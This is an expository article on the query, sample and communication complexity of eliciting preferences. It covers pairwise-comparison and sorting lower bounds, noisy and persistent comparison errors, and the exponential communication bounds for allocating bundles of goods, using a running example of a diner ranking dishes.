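# Query and Communication Complexity of Eliciting Human Preferences

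## What is counted: questions, samples and bits

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. Auctioneers do it before they divide up goods, election officials do it with ballots, and developers of language models do it when they show someone two draft responses and ask which is better. In the last case, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers fit a reward function to these judgements and then train a model to score well on it.

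An answer to "A or B?" conveys at most one bit, because there are only two possible replies, and people have preferences over far more things than anyone could show them two at a time. Theoretical computer scientists have quantified this problem, mostly by proving lower bounds. A lower bound is a proof that no method of a stated kind can succeed with fewer than a certain number of questions, observations or bits. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, the phrase "all algorithms" has no formal definition, so anyone who proves a lower bound must first specify which algorithms the proof covers.

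### Preferences, utilities and comparisons

A diner strictly prefers curry to soup if she would rather have the curry, and is indifferent if she would be equally happy with either. Her preferences are complete if, for every pair of dishes on the menu, she either strictly prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever she likes curry at least as much as soup and soup at least as much as salad, she also likes curry at least as much as salad. If her preferences are both complete and transitive, she can rank the whole menu, allowing for ties. That ranking is an ordinal preference, which gives the order of the dishes but not how much more she likes one than another.

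A utility function gives each dish a number, with higher numbers for dishes a diner likes more. If the function is ordinal, only the order matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, 1 describe the same preferences. In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the differences are meaningful too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Vilfredo Pareto argued over a century ago that social scientists should stick to ordinal comparisons because they had no accurate way to measure anything more.

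Real people do not always fit the definitions. The same encyclopedia entry describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, yet a drinker may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. Asking her only about neighbouring cups would not reveal that preference.

A pairwise comparison is a question that shows two options and asks which one the person prefers. Many of the older bounds assume that she always answers correctly. When she does not, researchers need a model of her mistakes, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

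$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}, \qquad u_i = \log \pi_i .$$

Developers use the second form to train reward models, with $u$ as the reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. If the curry has strength 3 and the soup strength 1, their utilities differ by about 1.1, and the diner picks the curry with probability 3/4.

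*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who used it for chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The review also derives the model from the condition that odds multiply, which shows how much the model assumes. If the curry beats the soup at 3 to 1 and the soup beats the salad at 2 to 1, then the curry must beat the salad at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, so no question about that pair is needed. A menu of 8 dishes has 28 pairs, but under the model, the 28 probabilities depend on only 7 differences in utility. If the model is right, there is much less to learn from the diner. But the model also rules out a diner who usually prefers curry to soup, soup to salad and salad to curry.

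### Three prices for one favourite

Suppose the diner knows which of 8 dishes is her favourite. If we number the dishes in binary from 000 to 111, she can name her favourite in 3 bits by reading out its number.

Now suppose that a waiter may only ask her pairwise comparisons. To find her favourite of 8 dishes, he needs 7 of them, even if she never makes a mistake. Lecture notes from IIT Guwahati prove the general version by marking every option that might still be the best. Each comparison removes at most one mark, from the loser, and the winner is not known until only one mark remains. If the waiter stops after 6 questions, at least two dishes have never lost, and either could still be her favourite.

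The gap between 3 and 7 comes from the form of the question. Suppose every ranking of the menu is equally likely and the waiter runs a knockout tournament. The four comparisons in the first round cut the candidates from 8 to 4, so together they yield one bit about the favourite, a quarter of a bit each. The two semi-finals together yield a second bit, and the final yields the third. Each early answer carries a full bit about her ranking, but most of that bit concerns the order of dishes that are not her favourite. If he could instead ask questions like "Is your favourite one of these four?", each answer would halve the number of candidates and he would finish in 3 questions.

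So far the diner has been reliable. Let her now pick her favourite over any other dish only three times in four, with each answer independent of the last. The favourite has to survive three rounds of the knockout, and with one question per match it does so with probability 0.75³, about 42%. If the waiter asks every question 11 times and goes with the majority, the favourite survives each match about 96.6% of the time and the tournament about 90% of the time. He has then collected 77 answers. He could trim that a little by ending a match as soon as one dish has six wins. (A real diner would probably just repeat herself, in which case the extra answers are worth nothing. Independence is a large assumption.)

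Questions, samples and bits are three different measures of how much information elicitation requires. Query complexity is the number of questions of a fixed type that a method needs to reach its goal, here 7 for pairwise comparisons and 3 for questions about groups of dishes. Sample complexity is the number of noisy observations it needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. The 77 answers are an upper limit on that number for a 90% chance of finding the right dish. Communication complexity is the number of bits that parties with private information must exchange, whatever questions they use, and here it is 3. A lower bound on bits therefore applies to every question format, while a lower bound on queries may not hold if a better type of question is allowed.

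*Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) considers an auctioneer who wants to split $n$ items between two bidders so that their total value is as high as possible. A value query asks a bidder what a given bundle is worth to him. A demand query gives him a price for each item and asks which bundle he would buy. Suppose the first bidder values any bundle at the sum of its items' values, while the second may have any preferences over the $2^n - 1$ possible bundles. Then $n + 1$ questions are enough, an observation the paper credits to Nisan. The auctioneer asks the first bidder for the value of each item, then quotes those values to the second bidder as prices and asks what he would buy. The second bidder chooses the bundle whose value to him most exceeds its value to the first bidder, which gives the best split.

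One question achieves a lot there, but it is a much bigger question than "A or B?". The reply names a subset of $n$ items, which can take $n$ bits, and the bidder has to search through his preferences to produce it. Neither the query count nor the bit count includes that mental effort. Two query bounds are comparable only if they allow the same questions, and even then the method with fewer queries may be more tiring for the person who answers.

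### The counting argument

The simplest lower bound needs no model of preferences at all. Let a questioner ask $T$ yes-or-no questions. There are at most $2^T$ possible sequences of answers, and after each sequence he can announce only one conclusion. If the truth could be any of $K$ cases, and each requires a different conclusion, then he needs $2^T \geq K$, which is the same as

$$T \geq \log_2 K .$$

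The bound is the same if he chooses each question based on earlier answers, because the number of possible answer sequences doesn't change. For the favourite among 8 dishes, $K = 8$ and the bound is 3. For a full ranking, $K$ is 8 × 7 × ... × 1 = 40,320 and the bound is 16, which is a special case of the sorting bound.

Counting gives only a lower bound, and the true minimum may be well above it. CSU Stanislaus' *Finding the Maximum of an Array* illustrates this with the same problem. Counting the possible positions of the largest of $N$ numbers gives a bound of only $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but the true minimum is $N - 1$. Proving the larger bound requires looking at what the comparisons can rule out, as the argument with the marks does.

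Most published bounds use asymptotic notation, which leaves out constants. A count is $O(f(n))$ if it grows no faster than $f(n)$ up to a constant factor, $\Omega(f(n))$ if it grows at least that fast, and $\Theta(f(n))$ if both hold. In this notation, finding a favourite among $n$ dishes by pairwise comparison takes $\Theta(n)$ questions, while naming it takes $\Theta(\log n)$ bits.

### Noisy answers and Fano's inequality

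Counting assumes that the questioner must always be right. When answers are noisy, he can only hope to be right most of the time, and the standard tool is Fano's inequality. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives the intuition. If there are $M$ equally likely cases, the questioner starts with $\log_2 M$ bits of uncertainty. After he guesses, there is at most one bit of uncertainty about whether the guess is right. He has to search among the other $M - 1$ cases only if it is wrong, which is rare for a good method. So little uncertainty remains, and the answers must have supplied nearly all of the original $\log_2 M$ bits. If they could not have carried that much, the method must fail often.

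If yes-or-no answers are error-free and the permitted failure rate is $\delta$, identifying the right one of $M$ cases takes at least $(1 - \delta)\log_2 M - 1$ questions. With a million cases, plain counting gives a minimum of 20 questions when no failures are allowed, and allowing a 10% failure rate lowers the bound only to 17.

Noise increases the number of answers needed far more. If a yes-or-no answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, it carries at most $1 - H(\varepsilon)$ bits, where $H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$ measures the uncertainty the noise adds. At an error rate of 25%, that is about 0.19 bits, and the bound for a million cases rises from 17 answers to 90. At 45%, it is about 0.007 bits, and the bound exceeds 2,300. An error rate of 45% is plausible, since it occurs under Bradley-Terry when two options differ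 in utility by 0.2.

### What the questioner wants to know

All of these figures depend on the goal. A full ranking is the most demanding thing to ask for, and it is often unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person who knows which of five objects she likes best has no reason to rank the other four. The gap between a full ranking and what is needed can be far wider when the options are bundles. In an example from Blum and colleagues, a collector will pay $100 for a complete set of items and no more than $50 if one is missing, while a rival bidder will pay at most $50 for the whole set. The auctioneer can conclude that he should sell everything to the collector while knowing almost nothing about how either bidder values the smaller bundles.

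Finding a good-enough option takes even fewer comparisons. If the diner would be content with any of her top four dishes out of 8, the waiter can pick any five dishes and find the best of those in 4 comparisons. Only four dishes fall outside her top four, so at least one of the five must be in it. The savings can be smaller in other problems. Scarlett and Cevher analyze group testing, in which a laboratory looks for a few defective items by testing them in pools. Allowing the laboratory to miss a tenth of the defective items lowers their bound on the number of tests by only about a tenth.

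A reward function assigns a number to every option, including options that nobody has compared. How hard it is to learn depends on whether the numbers themselves matter or only their order. Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. The right order is enough for picking the best of several known responses, but not for choosing between gambles, because whether to risk a good outcome for a chance at a better one depends on how much better it is.

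Noise in people's answers can help show how strongly they prefer one option to another. A perfectly reliable diner who prefers curry to soup will always choose curry, so however many pairwise comparisons she makes, we can't tell whether she likes it slightly more or vastly more. If her answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, we can infer the size of the difference from how often she picks soup. This cardinal information comes entirely from the assumption about how she errs, so if that assumption is wrong, the estimated differences are wrong too, even when the ranking is right.

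*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) distinguishes sample complexity, which counts every comparison equally, from regret, which gives more weight to comparisons between bad options. Regret is the natural measure when the person has to experience the options while the learner is still looking for the best one.

### Fixed lists, hard cases and easy ones

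A questioner is adaptive if he chooses each question after hearing the previous answers. Finding the favourite dish in 7 comparisons requires this, because the winners of earlier comparisons are then compared with each other. If the waiter had to print his questions in advance, he would need all 28 pairs. If he left out a pair, those two dishes might be her first and second choices, and no answer would show which she preferred. Adaptivity saves nothing when he can ask about groups of dishes. He can print "Is the first binary digit of your favourite's number a 1?" and the same question for the other two digits, so 3 questions still suffice.

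The last distinction is between worst-case and instance-dependent bounds. A worst-case bound holds for the hardest input that the assumptions permit. Scarlett and Cevher describe the usual proof, which constructs a set of cases that are difficult to tell apart and shows that no method can do well on all of them. An instance-dependent bound varies with the input. For noisy comparisons, the most important feature of the input is the gap, the distance between 1/2 and the probability that the better option wins. Busa-Fekete and colleagues use the gap to measure difficulty. The calculation above supports this choice, since cutting the gap from 0.25 to 0.05 made each answer about 26 times less informative. When the gap is zero, no finite number of comparisons can determine which option is better. A worst-case bound on finding the exact best option is therefore infinite unless researchers assume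 a minimum gap. Without that assumption, they have to accept an option that is close to the best.

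## Ranking by comparison: sorting bounds and unreliable answers

Suppose the waiter wants the diner's full ranking of a menu of 100 dishes. There are 100! = 100 × 99 × ... × 1 possible rankings, about $9 \times 10^{157}$, and each is a different conclusion. By the counting argument, he needs at least $\log_2(100!) \approx 524.8$ comparisons, so 525. For $n$ dishes the bound is

$$T \geq \log_2(n!) \approx n\log_2 n - 1.44\,n .$$

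The menu has 4,950 pairs, so the bound does not rule out skipping about nine questions in ten. Transitivity makes this possible. If the diner ranks curry above soup and soup above salad, the waiter can infer that curry ranks above salad without asking. Binary insertion, a simple method, comes close to the bound. The waiter keeps a ranked list and adds one dish at a time. He asks the diner to compare the new dish with the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs to, and so on until he finds its place. Placing the hundredth dish takes at most 7 questions, and ranking the whole menu takes at most 573.

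The bound assumes that all $n!$ rankings are possible. If the dishes differed only in how spicy they were, far fewer rankings could occur and the bound would drop.

### Where counting falls short

Twelve dishes have 479,001,600 possible rankings, just below $2^{29}$ = 536,870,912, so counting gives a lower bound of 29 comparisons. The true minimum is 30. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, credit this result to Mark Wells, who used an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s.

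Counting would give the exact number of questions needed if every question split the surviving rankings evenly, but often no such question exists. For example, once the diner has put curry above soup, salad can come first, second or third, and these three rankings can't be split evenly. With 12 dishes, 29 questions leave very little room for uneven splits, and Wells's search showed that, whatever questions the waiter chooses, some sequence of answers requires more than 29.

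Stober and Weiß ran a similar search for larger menus and found that 16, 17 and 18 dishes need 46, 50 and 54 comparisons, respectively. Each figure is one more than the counting bound, and the first refutes Donald Knuth's conjecture that 45 would be enough for 16 dishes. With these results, the exact minimum is known for every menu of up to 22 dishes, and it never exceeds the counting bound by more than one.

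Finding a favourite among 100 dishes takes 99 comparisons, by the argument with the marks, whereas counting the possible answers gives a lower bound of only 7. For 100 dishes, a full ranking therefore takes about five times as many comparisons as finding a favourite, and for a million dishes it takes about 18 times as many.

### Independent mistakes

Suppose each answer is wrong with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, and the waiter gets an independent answer each time he repeats a question. He could repeat every question and take the majority answer. In *Computing with Noisy Information* (1994), Feige, Raghavan and colleagues worked out when this takes more questions than necessary.

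Suppose a method asks $d$ questions of a reliable person, and the waiter will accept a failure rate of $\delta$ for the whole task. With an unreliable person, repeating each question on the order of $\log(d/\delta)$ times keeps the probability of a wrong majority to at most $\delta/d$, so the whole task fails with probability at most $\delta$. Feige and colleagues compared this approach with the best possible method. The table gives their results up to constant factors, for any fixed $\varepsilon$ strictly between 0 and 1/2.

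| Task | Reliable answers | Repeating every question | Best possible with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert one dish into a ranking of $n$ | $\log n$ | $\log n \times \log(\log n/\delta)$ | $\log(n/\delta)$ |
| Find the favourite of $n$ | $n$ | $n\log(n/\delta)$ | $n\log(1/\delta)$ |
| Rank $n$ dishes | $n\log n$ | $n\log n \times \log(n/\delta)$ | $n\log(n/\delta)$ |
| Merge two rankings of $n$ dishes | $n$ | $n\log(n/\delta)$ | $n\log(n/\delta)$ |

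If the waiter accepts a fixed failure rate of, say, 5%, noise multiplies the number of questions in the first three tasks only by a constant. In merging, the number must grow by a factor on the order of $\log n$. Merging takes only a question or two per dish when the diner is reliable. With unreliable answers, any of about $n$ placements could go wrong, so each needs on the order of $\log n$ answers. A full ranking takes about $\log n$ questions per dish even with a reliable diner, so noise does not change its order of growth.

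Finding the favourite takes few questions because most mistakes do no harm. In a knockout among 1,024 dishes, the favourite plays in only 10 of the 1,023 matches, and mistakes in the other matches can't eliminate it. Half of all the matches are in the first round, so repeating questions there adds the most to the total. Feige and colleagues propose a tournament with one question per match in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. With $\varepsilon$ = 1/4 and 1,024 dishes, it takes 3,049 answers and the favourite wins about 45% of the time. If the waiter instead asked three questions in every match, he would need 3,069 answers and the favourite would win only about 18% of the time. To bring the failure rate down to $\delta$, he multiplies the number of questions in each round by a constant times $\log(1/\delta)$.

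When the waiter inserts a dish into a ranking, he can recover from mistakes by backtracking. Before each step, he compares the new dish with the dishes at the two ends of the stretch he is searching, to check that it still belongs there. If an answer contradicts this, he goes back to the previous, longer stretch, so a mistake adds a few questions instead of ruining the search. As long as he moves in the right direction more often than the wrong one, he finds the dish's place in on the order of $\log(n/\delta)$ questions. Inserting all the dishes this way, each with a failure rate of $\delta/n$, gives the bound for ranking in the table.

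Even with 100 dishes, plain repetition wastes many answers. With $\varepsilon$ = 1/4, a waiter who uses binary insertion and wants the whole ranking to be right nine times in ten must ask each of up to 573 questions 45 times, for a total of nearly 26,000 answers. Most of those answers come after the comparison is already settled. He could instead stop repeating a question as soon as one dish is eight answers ahead of the other. This would take about 16 answers per question on average, or roughly 9,200 in all, for about the same reliability, according to the analysis of this kind of stopping rule in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023).

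### Exact costs at a given error rate

Constant factors matter to anyone who has to pay for the answers, and theorists have now found them for both the favourite and the full ranking. Both depend on the cost of settling one pair. With the stopping rule, getting a single comparison right except with a small probability $\delta$ takes about

$$\frac{\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}$$

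answers on average. At a 25% error rate this is $1.26\log_2(1/\delta)$.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, proved that finding the favourite among $n$ dishes requires $n$ times this amount, in the limit as $\delta$ goes to zero. Their lower bound rests on a counting argument. If the waiter asks $m$ questions, some dish appears in at most on the order of $m/n$ of them, so a short run of wrong answers could have hidden that it was the favourite. They also give a version of the bound that holds without taking a limit. For 100 dishes, a 25% error rate and a 1% failure rate, it requires at least 586 answers on average in the worst case, compared with 99 from a reliable diner.

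For a full ranking, Gu and Xu proved that

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-H(\varepsilon)} + \frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)\log_2\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\right) n\log_2 n$$

answers are both necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that tends to 1 as $n$ grows, if the failure rate is to tend to zero. At a 25% error rate the bracket is 5.30 + 1.26 = 6.56. A diner who is wrong a quarter of the time therefore has to answer about six and a half times as many questions as one who is never wrong. At 10% the factor is 2.28, and at 45% it is about 173.

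The first term arises because a ranking contains about $n\log_2 n$ bits, and at a 25% error rate each answer carries at most 0.19 of a bit. The second term arises because, even if the waiter were given the correct ranking, he would have to confirm that each dish beats the one just below it. There are $n-1$ such pairs, and his error rate on each can be only about $1/n$.

The two numbers of comparisons must be added together, which needs proof because one answer might serve both purposes. Gu and Xu prove it by dividing the true ranking into blocks of $\log n$ neighbouring dishes. Comparisons between dishes in different blocks must supply nearly all the information about where each dish belongs, but they do not help order neighbours inside a block. The waiter therefore needs additional comparisons within each block.

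Their optimal method separates the two jobs in a similar way. The waiter first ranks a small random sample of the dishes, then uses this ranking to sort the rest into short stretches, accepting some mistakes. He compares dishes carefully only within each stretch, and at the end he deals with the few that landed in the wrong stretch. Pure insertion can't match this because each dish needs checking against both neighbours as it goes in, which raises the factor at a 25% error rate to at least 7.82.

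For 100 dishes, Gu and Xu's formula gives about 4,360 answers, but this is only a rough guide because the formula omits smaller terms that still matter at this size. Without noise, for example, its leading term gives 664 comparisons, while binary insertion never needs more than 573.

### When the diner repeats her mistakes

All of these methods rely on getting an independent answer each time a question is repeated. The 2025 paper *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* names two alternatives that researchers have studied. In the Rényi-Ulam game, the person answering may lie, but only up to a fixed number of times. In the other model, errors are still random, but repeating a question always gets the same answer.

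A few lies add only a few questions to a search. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, cite a result by Rivest and colleagues that finding one of $n$ numbers despite up to $k$ lies takes $\log_2 n + k\log_2\log_2 n + O(k\log k)$ questions. For a million numbers, the second term adds about 4.3 questions per lie. The limit of $k$ lies doesn't grow with the number of questions, which makes the questioner's task easier.

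Persistent mistakes are much harder to deal with. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, consider a person who compares each pair wrongly with a fixed probability below 1/2, independently of the other pairs, and who gives the same answer if asked again. Their examples are a football league, where the result of a match stands, and a panel in which a single expert judges each pair of items. The model also fits a diner who remembers what she said last time.

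In this model the waiter can't recover the true ranking of a long menu, even if he asks about every pair. Suppose curry comes directly above soup in the diner's true ranking. Every other dish is either better than both or worse than both, so comparisons with other dishes don't help show which of the two she prefers. Only her answer about curry and soup does, and it may be wrong. A menu of 100 dishes has 99 pairs of neighbours, so she has almost certainly misjudged some.

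Geissmann and colleagues extend this argument to dishes that are $d$ places apart. They imagine swapping the two dishes in the true ranking, along with all the answers about them. The waiter sees exactly the same answers as before, so a method that was right in the first case is wrong in the second. For the second case to arise, at most $2d-1$ answers have to change from right to wrong, and each change makes the case less likely by a factor of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Any method therefore puts the two dishes in the wrong order with probability at least

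$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2d-1}.$$

At a 25% error rate, this limit is 1/6 for neighbours, 1/54 for dishes two places apart and 1/486 for dishes three places apart. A waiter who wants to know only her favourite will also fail at least a sixth of the time, however many questions he asks, because her first and second choices are neighbours.

He can still get close to the true ranking. Braverman and Mossel look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the diner's answers, which is also the most likely one if every answer has the same chance of being wrong. For arbitrary answers this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists believe none exists. But when the mistakes are random, their algorithm finds this ranking with high probability using only on the order of $n\log n$ questions.

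They also proved that, with high probability, the dishes' displacements from their true places add up to at most a constant times $n$, and no single dish is more than a constant times $\log n$ places off. The average displacement therefore stays bounded as the menu grows, while the largest grows slowly. Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* that no method can improve on these growth rates.

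Braverman and Mossel's algorithm asks few questions, but the computation afterwards is impractically slow. Its running time is a power of $n$, and Geissmann and colleagues (2025) put the exponent in the original proof at roughly $110{,}525/(1-2\varepsilon)^4$, which is about 1.8 million when the error rate $\varepsilon$ is 25%. Their own algorithm, RiffleSort, achieves the same growth rates for displacement in time proportional to $n\log n$ if the error rate is below 25%.

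Neither result is much use to the waiter with a menu of 100 dishes. The proof for RiffleSort gives an upper bound of more than 300,000 places on the expected displacement of a single dish. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem bounds only how displacement grows on very long lists.

### What a fixed error rate leaves out

People make more mistakes when two options are close, as the Bradley-Terry model implies. The methods of Feige and colleagues allow error rates to vary from pair to pair, as long as they all stay below a fixed limit that is less than 1/2. Neighbouring dishes may well break that condition. If 100 dishes are evenly spaced over a utility range of 5, the diner ranks the worst dish above the best less than 1% of the time, but she gets neighbours the wrong way round almost 49% of the time. A full ranking has to settle those neighbouring pairs, so Gu and Xu's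 factor of 6.56 could be far too low for her even if she is wrong only a quarter of the time on average.

The diner may also have no consistent ranking. If she prefers curry to soup, soup to salad and salad to curry, a waiter who asks only about the first two pairs will wrongly infer that she prefers curry to salad. Sorting methods rely on such inferences to ask fewer questions, so they can produce a ranking without revealing the cycle.

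## Outcomes built from many parts: exponential communication, 1979 to 2006

Suppose the restaurant replaces its list of dishes with 30 small plates, and the diner may order any selection of them. She now has $2^{30} - 1$ possible meals, just over a billion. If her preferences over meals can be anything, the waiter needs about a billion pairwise comparisons to find her favourite, but she could name it in 30 bits by saying yes or no to each plate. In general, $m$ parts that can each be included or left out make about $2^m$ outcomes.

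Naming a favourite works only when one person's preferences determine the outcome. Suppose two diners want to divide the plates between them to maximize their total enjoyment. Neither can name the best division, because it depends on what the other likes. They have to talk, so the relevant measure is communication complexity.

### Two people with private information

*Some complexity questions related to distributive computing* (Yao, 1979) considers two people who each know a number that the other does not. They want to work out something that depends on both numbers, and they take turns sending bits, following an agreed method called a protocol. Yao asks for the fewest bits a protocol can use to do this. He notes that one bit is enough to find out whether the sum of the two numbers is even, because the first person only has to say whether his number is odd.

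In *Communication Complexity*, Razborov measures a protocol between two people, Alice and Bob, by the number of bits it uses on the worst input. Alice can always send Bob everything she knows and let him reply with the answer. According to Razborov, surprisingly few interesting problems have a much better protocol.

A proof of this kind has to cover every protocol. Yao's method does this by considering only the transcript, the complete record of the bits sent. Suppose Alice's input $x$ and Bob's input $y$ produce the same transcript as $x'$ and $y'$. Then $x$ and $y'$ must produce it too, because each person's messages depend only on their own input and the messages already sent. The transcript includes the answer, so the answer must be the same for all three pairs.

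This gives a simple way to prove lower bounds. A fooling set is a collection of input pairs that all have the same answer, chosen so that exchanging inputs between any two of the pairs produces at least one pair with a different answer. No two members can share a transcript, so by the counting argument a set with $K$ members requires at least $\log_2 K$ bits. For example, suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of $N$ possible files and want to know whether their files are identical. The $N$ pairs of identical files form a fooling set, so Alice and Bob need at least $\log_2 N$ bits, about as many as Alice would need to send her whole file.

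The most useful problem for studying preferences is set disjointness. Alice and Bob each have a list of the dishes they are willing to eat, from a menu of $n$, and want to know whether any dish is on both. For each possible list $S$, consider the case where Alice's list is $S$ and Bob's list is everything not in $S$, so they have no dish in common. Take two such cases, with different lists $S$ and $T$. At least one dish is on one of these lists but not the other. If it is on $S$ but not $T$, it is on both Alice's list from the first case and Bob's from the second. If it is on $T$ but not $S$, it is on both Alice's list from the second case and Bob's from the first. The $2^n$ cases therefore form a fooling set, and Alice and Bob need at least $n$ bits, as many as Alice would need to send her whole list.

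Alice and Bob can compare files using far fewer bits if they accept a small chance of error. They use shared coin flips to choose random positions in the files, then compare whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. If the files differ, each check detects it half the time, so ten checks miss a difference only about once in 1,000. For set disjointness, however, the number of bits still grows in proportion to $n$, even if the answer has to be right only two times in three.

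### Dividing goods between two bidders

For a menu of 100 dishes, 100 bits is no great burden. The trouble starts when the entries on the list are bundles. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, studied the auctioneer's problem of finding the split of $m$ items with the highest total value. They assume that an extra item never makes a bundle worth less. They proved that, even with two bidders, a protocol that always finds the best split must in the worst case convey at least $2^m - 1$ numbers, which is what one bidder would need to state her value for every bundle. If bidders value every bundle at either 0 or 1, the protocol needs at least

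$$\binom{m}{m/2} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi m}}\; 2^m$$

bits, where the left-hand side is the number of bundles that contain exactly half the items.

The proof uses a fooling set. Let Alice have any valuation $v$, and let Bob value each bundle at exactly what Alice would lose by giving it up. If Alice keeps the bundle $S$, she has $v(S)$, and Bob values the rest at $v(\text{all}) - v(S)$. The total is $v(\text{all})$ however they split the items, so every split is equally good. Now suppose a different valuation $w$, with its own matching Bob, led to the same transcript. Then Alice with $v$ and the Bob who matches $w$ would also produce that transcript, and the protocol would announce the same split. If that split gives Alice $S$, it can be the best one only if

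$$v(S) - w(S) \geq v(T) - w(T) \quad \text{for every bundle } T.$$

Pairing $w$ with the Bob who matches $v$ gives the reverse inequality, so $v$ and $w$ differ by the same amount on every bundle. Since both assign 0 to the empty bundle, they are identical, which means that two different valuations can't share a transcript.

For 40 items, the second bound is about 138 billion bits, or 16 gigabytes. Nisan and Segal calculate that a typist would need 164 years to enter that much data.

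An auctioneer who will accept an approximate optimum can sell everything as a single lot to whichever of two bidders will pay more, which always achieves at least half of the best possible total. Nisan and Segal proved that guaranteeing any more than half takes at least $\binom{m}{m/2}$ bits. If all values are 0 or 1, the best total is at most 2, so a protocol that guarantees more than half must find a split worth 2 whenever there is one. The typist would therefore still need 164 years to guarantee more than a single-lot sale does.

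With $N$ bidders, selling all the items as a single lot guarantees a share of $1/N$. Guaranteeing a larger share takes a number of bits exponential in $m/N^2$, so the bound weakens quickly as the number of bidders grows. With 40 items and five bidders, the formula gives less than one bit. When there are more than $\sqrt{m}$ bidders, a simple greedy protocol beats the single lot by guaranteeing a share of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

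All of these bounds are for the worst case. Nisan and Segal also constructed probability distributions over valuations for which the average number of bits is exponential, but they do not claim that these distributions are realistic.

### Why prices are unavoidable

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices summarize scattered knowledge that nobody could send to a central planner. Nisan and Segal proved that, in their setting, any protocol that finds the best split must also reveal prices that support it. At these prices, each bidder gets the bundle whose value to her most exceeds its price, and no other split would bring in more revenue.

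Anyone who reads the transcript can work out the prices. For each bundle, the reader considers every valuation Alice might have, given what she said, and finds the most by which she could prefer that bundle to the one she receives. The reader sets the price difference between the two bundles at that amount, so she cannot gain by switching, and then does the same for Bob. Any valuation of Alice's that fits the transcript can be paired with any of Bob's that fits it, so the most extreme valuations of both could occur together. The announced split must be best even in that case, so no other split brings in more revenue.

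The result assumes that bidders are honest, so the prices are needed for information, not incentives. An ordinary market needs only one price per good, but Nisan and Segal's auction may need a different price for every bundle and every bidder, and announcing these prices takes as long as describing one bidder's preferences in full. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) extended the result to a large class of rules for collective choice, with a set of permitted alternatives for each person in place of prices. Other researchers have since counted the bits that voting rules need and the bits that people and AI systems must exchange to reach agreement.

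### A short proof for policies with several goals

The same difficulty arises when two people choose a policy together. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy's outcome by $d$ nonnegative scores, one for each goal, such as survival on the waiting list or fairness to disadvantaged patients. The squares of the scores must add up to 1, so raising one score means lowering another.

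Alice and Bob each say yes or no to every outcome. Their preferences are monotone: if either says yes to an outcome, that person also says yes to any outcome that is at least as good on every goal. They want an outcome that gets as many yeses as possible. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that any protocol for this needs $2^{\Omega(d)}$ bits in the worst case, even if it only has to succeed two times in three. The proof turns the problem into set disjointness.

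Let $d$ be even, and let $S$ be any set of half the goals. Let $p_S$ be the outcome that scores $\sqrt{2/d}$ on each goal in $S$ and 0 on the others. It is permitted because the squares of its scores add up to $(d/2)(2/d) = 1$. With four goals there are six such outcomes, including (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0).

Alice can have any collection $A$ of these half-sized sets. She says yes to an outcome if, for some $S$ in $A$, it scores at least as high as $p_S$ on every goal, so her preferences are monotone. Among the permitted outcomes, she says yes only to the points $p_S$ with $S$ in $A$. Any other outcome that scored at least as high as $p_S$ on every goal would score higher on at least one, so the squares of its scores would add up to more than 1. Bob has his own collection $B$ and answers in the same way.

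An outcome can therefore get two yeses only if it is $p_S$ for some $S$ in both collections. Suppose a protocol finds the best outcome using $c$ bits. Alice then sends Bob one more bit to tell him whether she says yes to it. If both say yes, their collections overlap, and otherwise the collections have nothing in common. This solves set disjointness in $c + 1$ bits, with half-sized sets in place of dishes. There are $\binom{d}{d/2}$ half-sized sets, which is at least $2^d/(d+1)$, and disjointness needs a number of bits proportional to the number of sets. For protocols that may err a third of the time, Zilberstein and colleagues rely on proofs published in the early 1990s for this last step.

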